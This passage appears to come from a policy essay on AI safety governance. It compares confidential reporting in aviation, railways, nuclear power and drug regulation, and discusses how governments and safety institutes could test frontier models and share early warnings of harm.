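Kolt and colleagues suggest protecting developers from legal liability for what they report. Such protections have had mixed results. Wei and Heim note that the American system for confidential aviation reports has received more than two million reports since 1975. NASA runs it so that pilots need not report to their regulator. A similar NASA system for railways attracted only 23 of about 800 companies. Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model suits AI developers, who compete fiercely and already hold back technical details.

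Tests by public institutes avoid part of the problem, since the developer doesn't choose how hard they look. But the developer can still refuse them access to the model, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1 for testers outside the United States. The direct solution would be to require testing before release, which would bring AI closer to the licensing that medicines have had since the 1960s. Many developers would oppose this, and it might delay useful models, as critics said the 1962 drug law delayed useful drugs.

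For an emergency that is already crossing borders, the nuclear industry's arrangements are probably a better model than the drug-safety system. A reactor accident can harm people in countries that never built a reactor, much as an AI agent can attack a country where nobody uses it. Nuclear reporting systems also seem to accept reports of dangerous conditions, not just actual events, according to Wei and Heim.

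Before an emergency, drug safety is a closer comparison for AI than nuclear safety is. Like a drug, a frontier model is a commercial product with millions of users, and its maker holds much of the evidence about it. Several governments must judge it from incomplete data while people are already benefiting from it. Governments could base an emergency alarm on nuclear practice and still share early suspicions of harm as drug regulators do.

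Sharing warnings about AI can be useful even though institutes lack a drug regulator's power to stop sales. That lack of power is the hardest objection to answer, and it is largely true that developers can ignore the reports institutes exchange. But possible victims can use a warning to protect themselves even if the developer changes nothing, much as doctors could use the 2021 advice on vaccine-related clots. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) ranks the sharing of incidents and other warnings second in importance among its priorities for AI security, partly because organisations now learn about failures in isolation.
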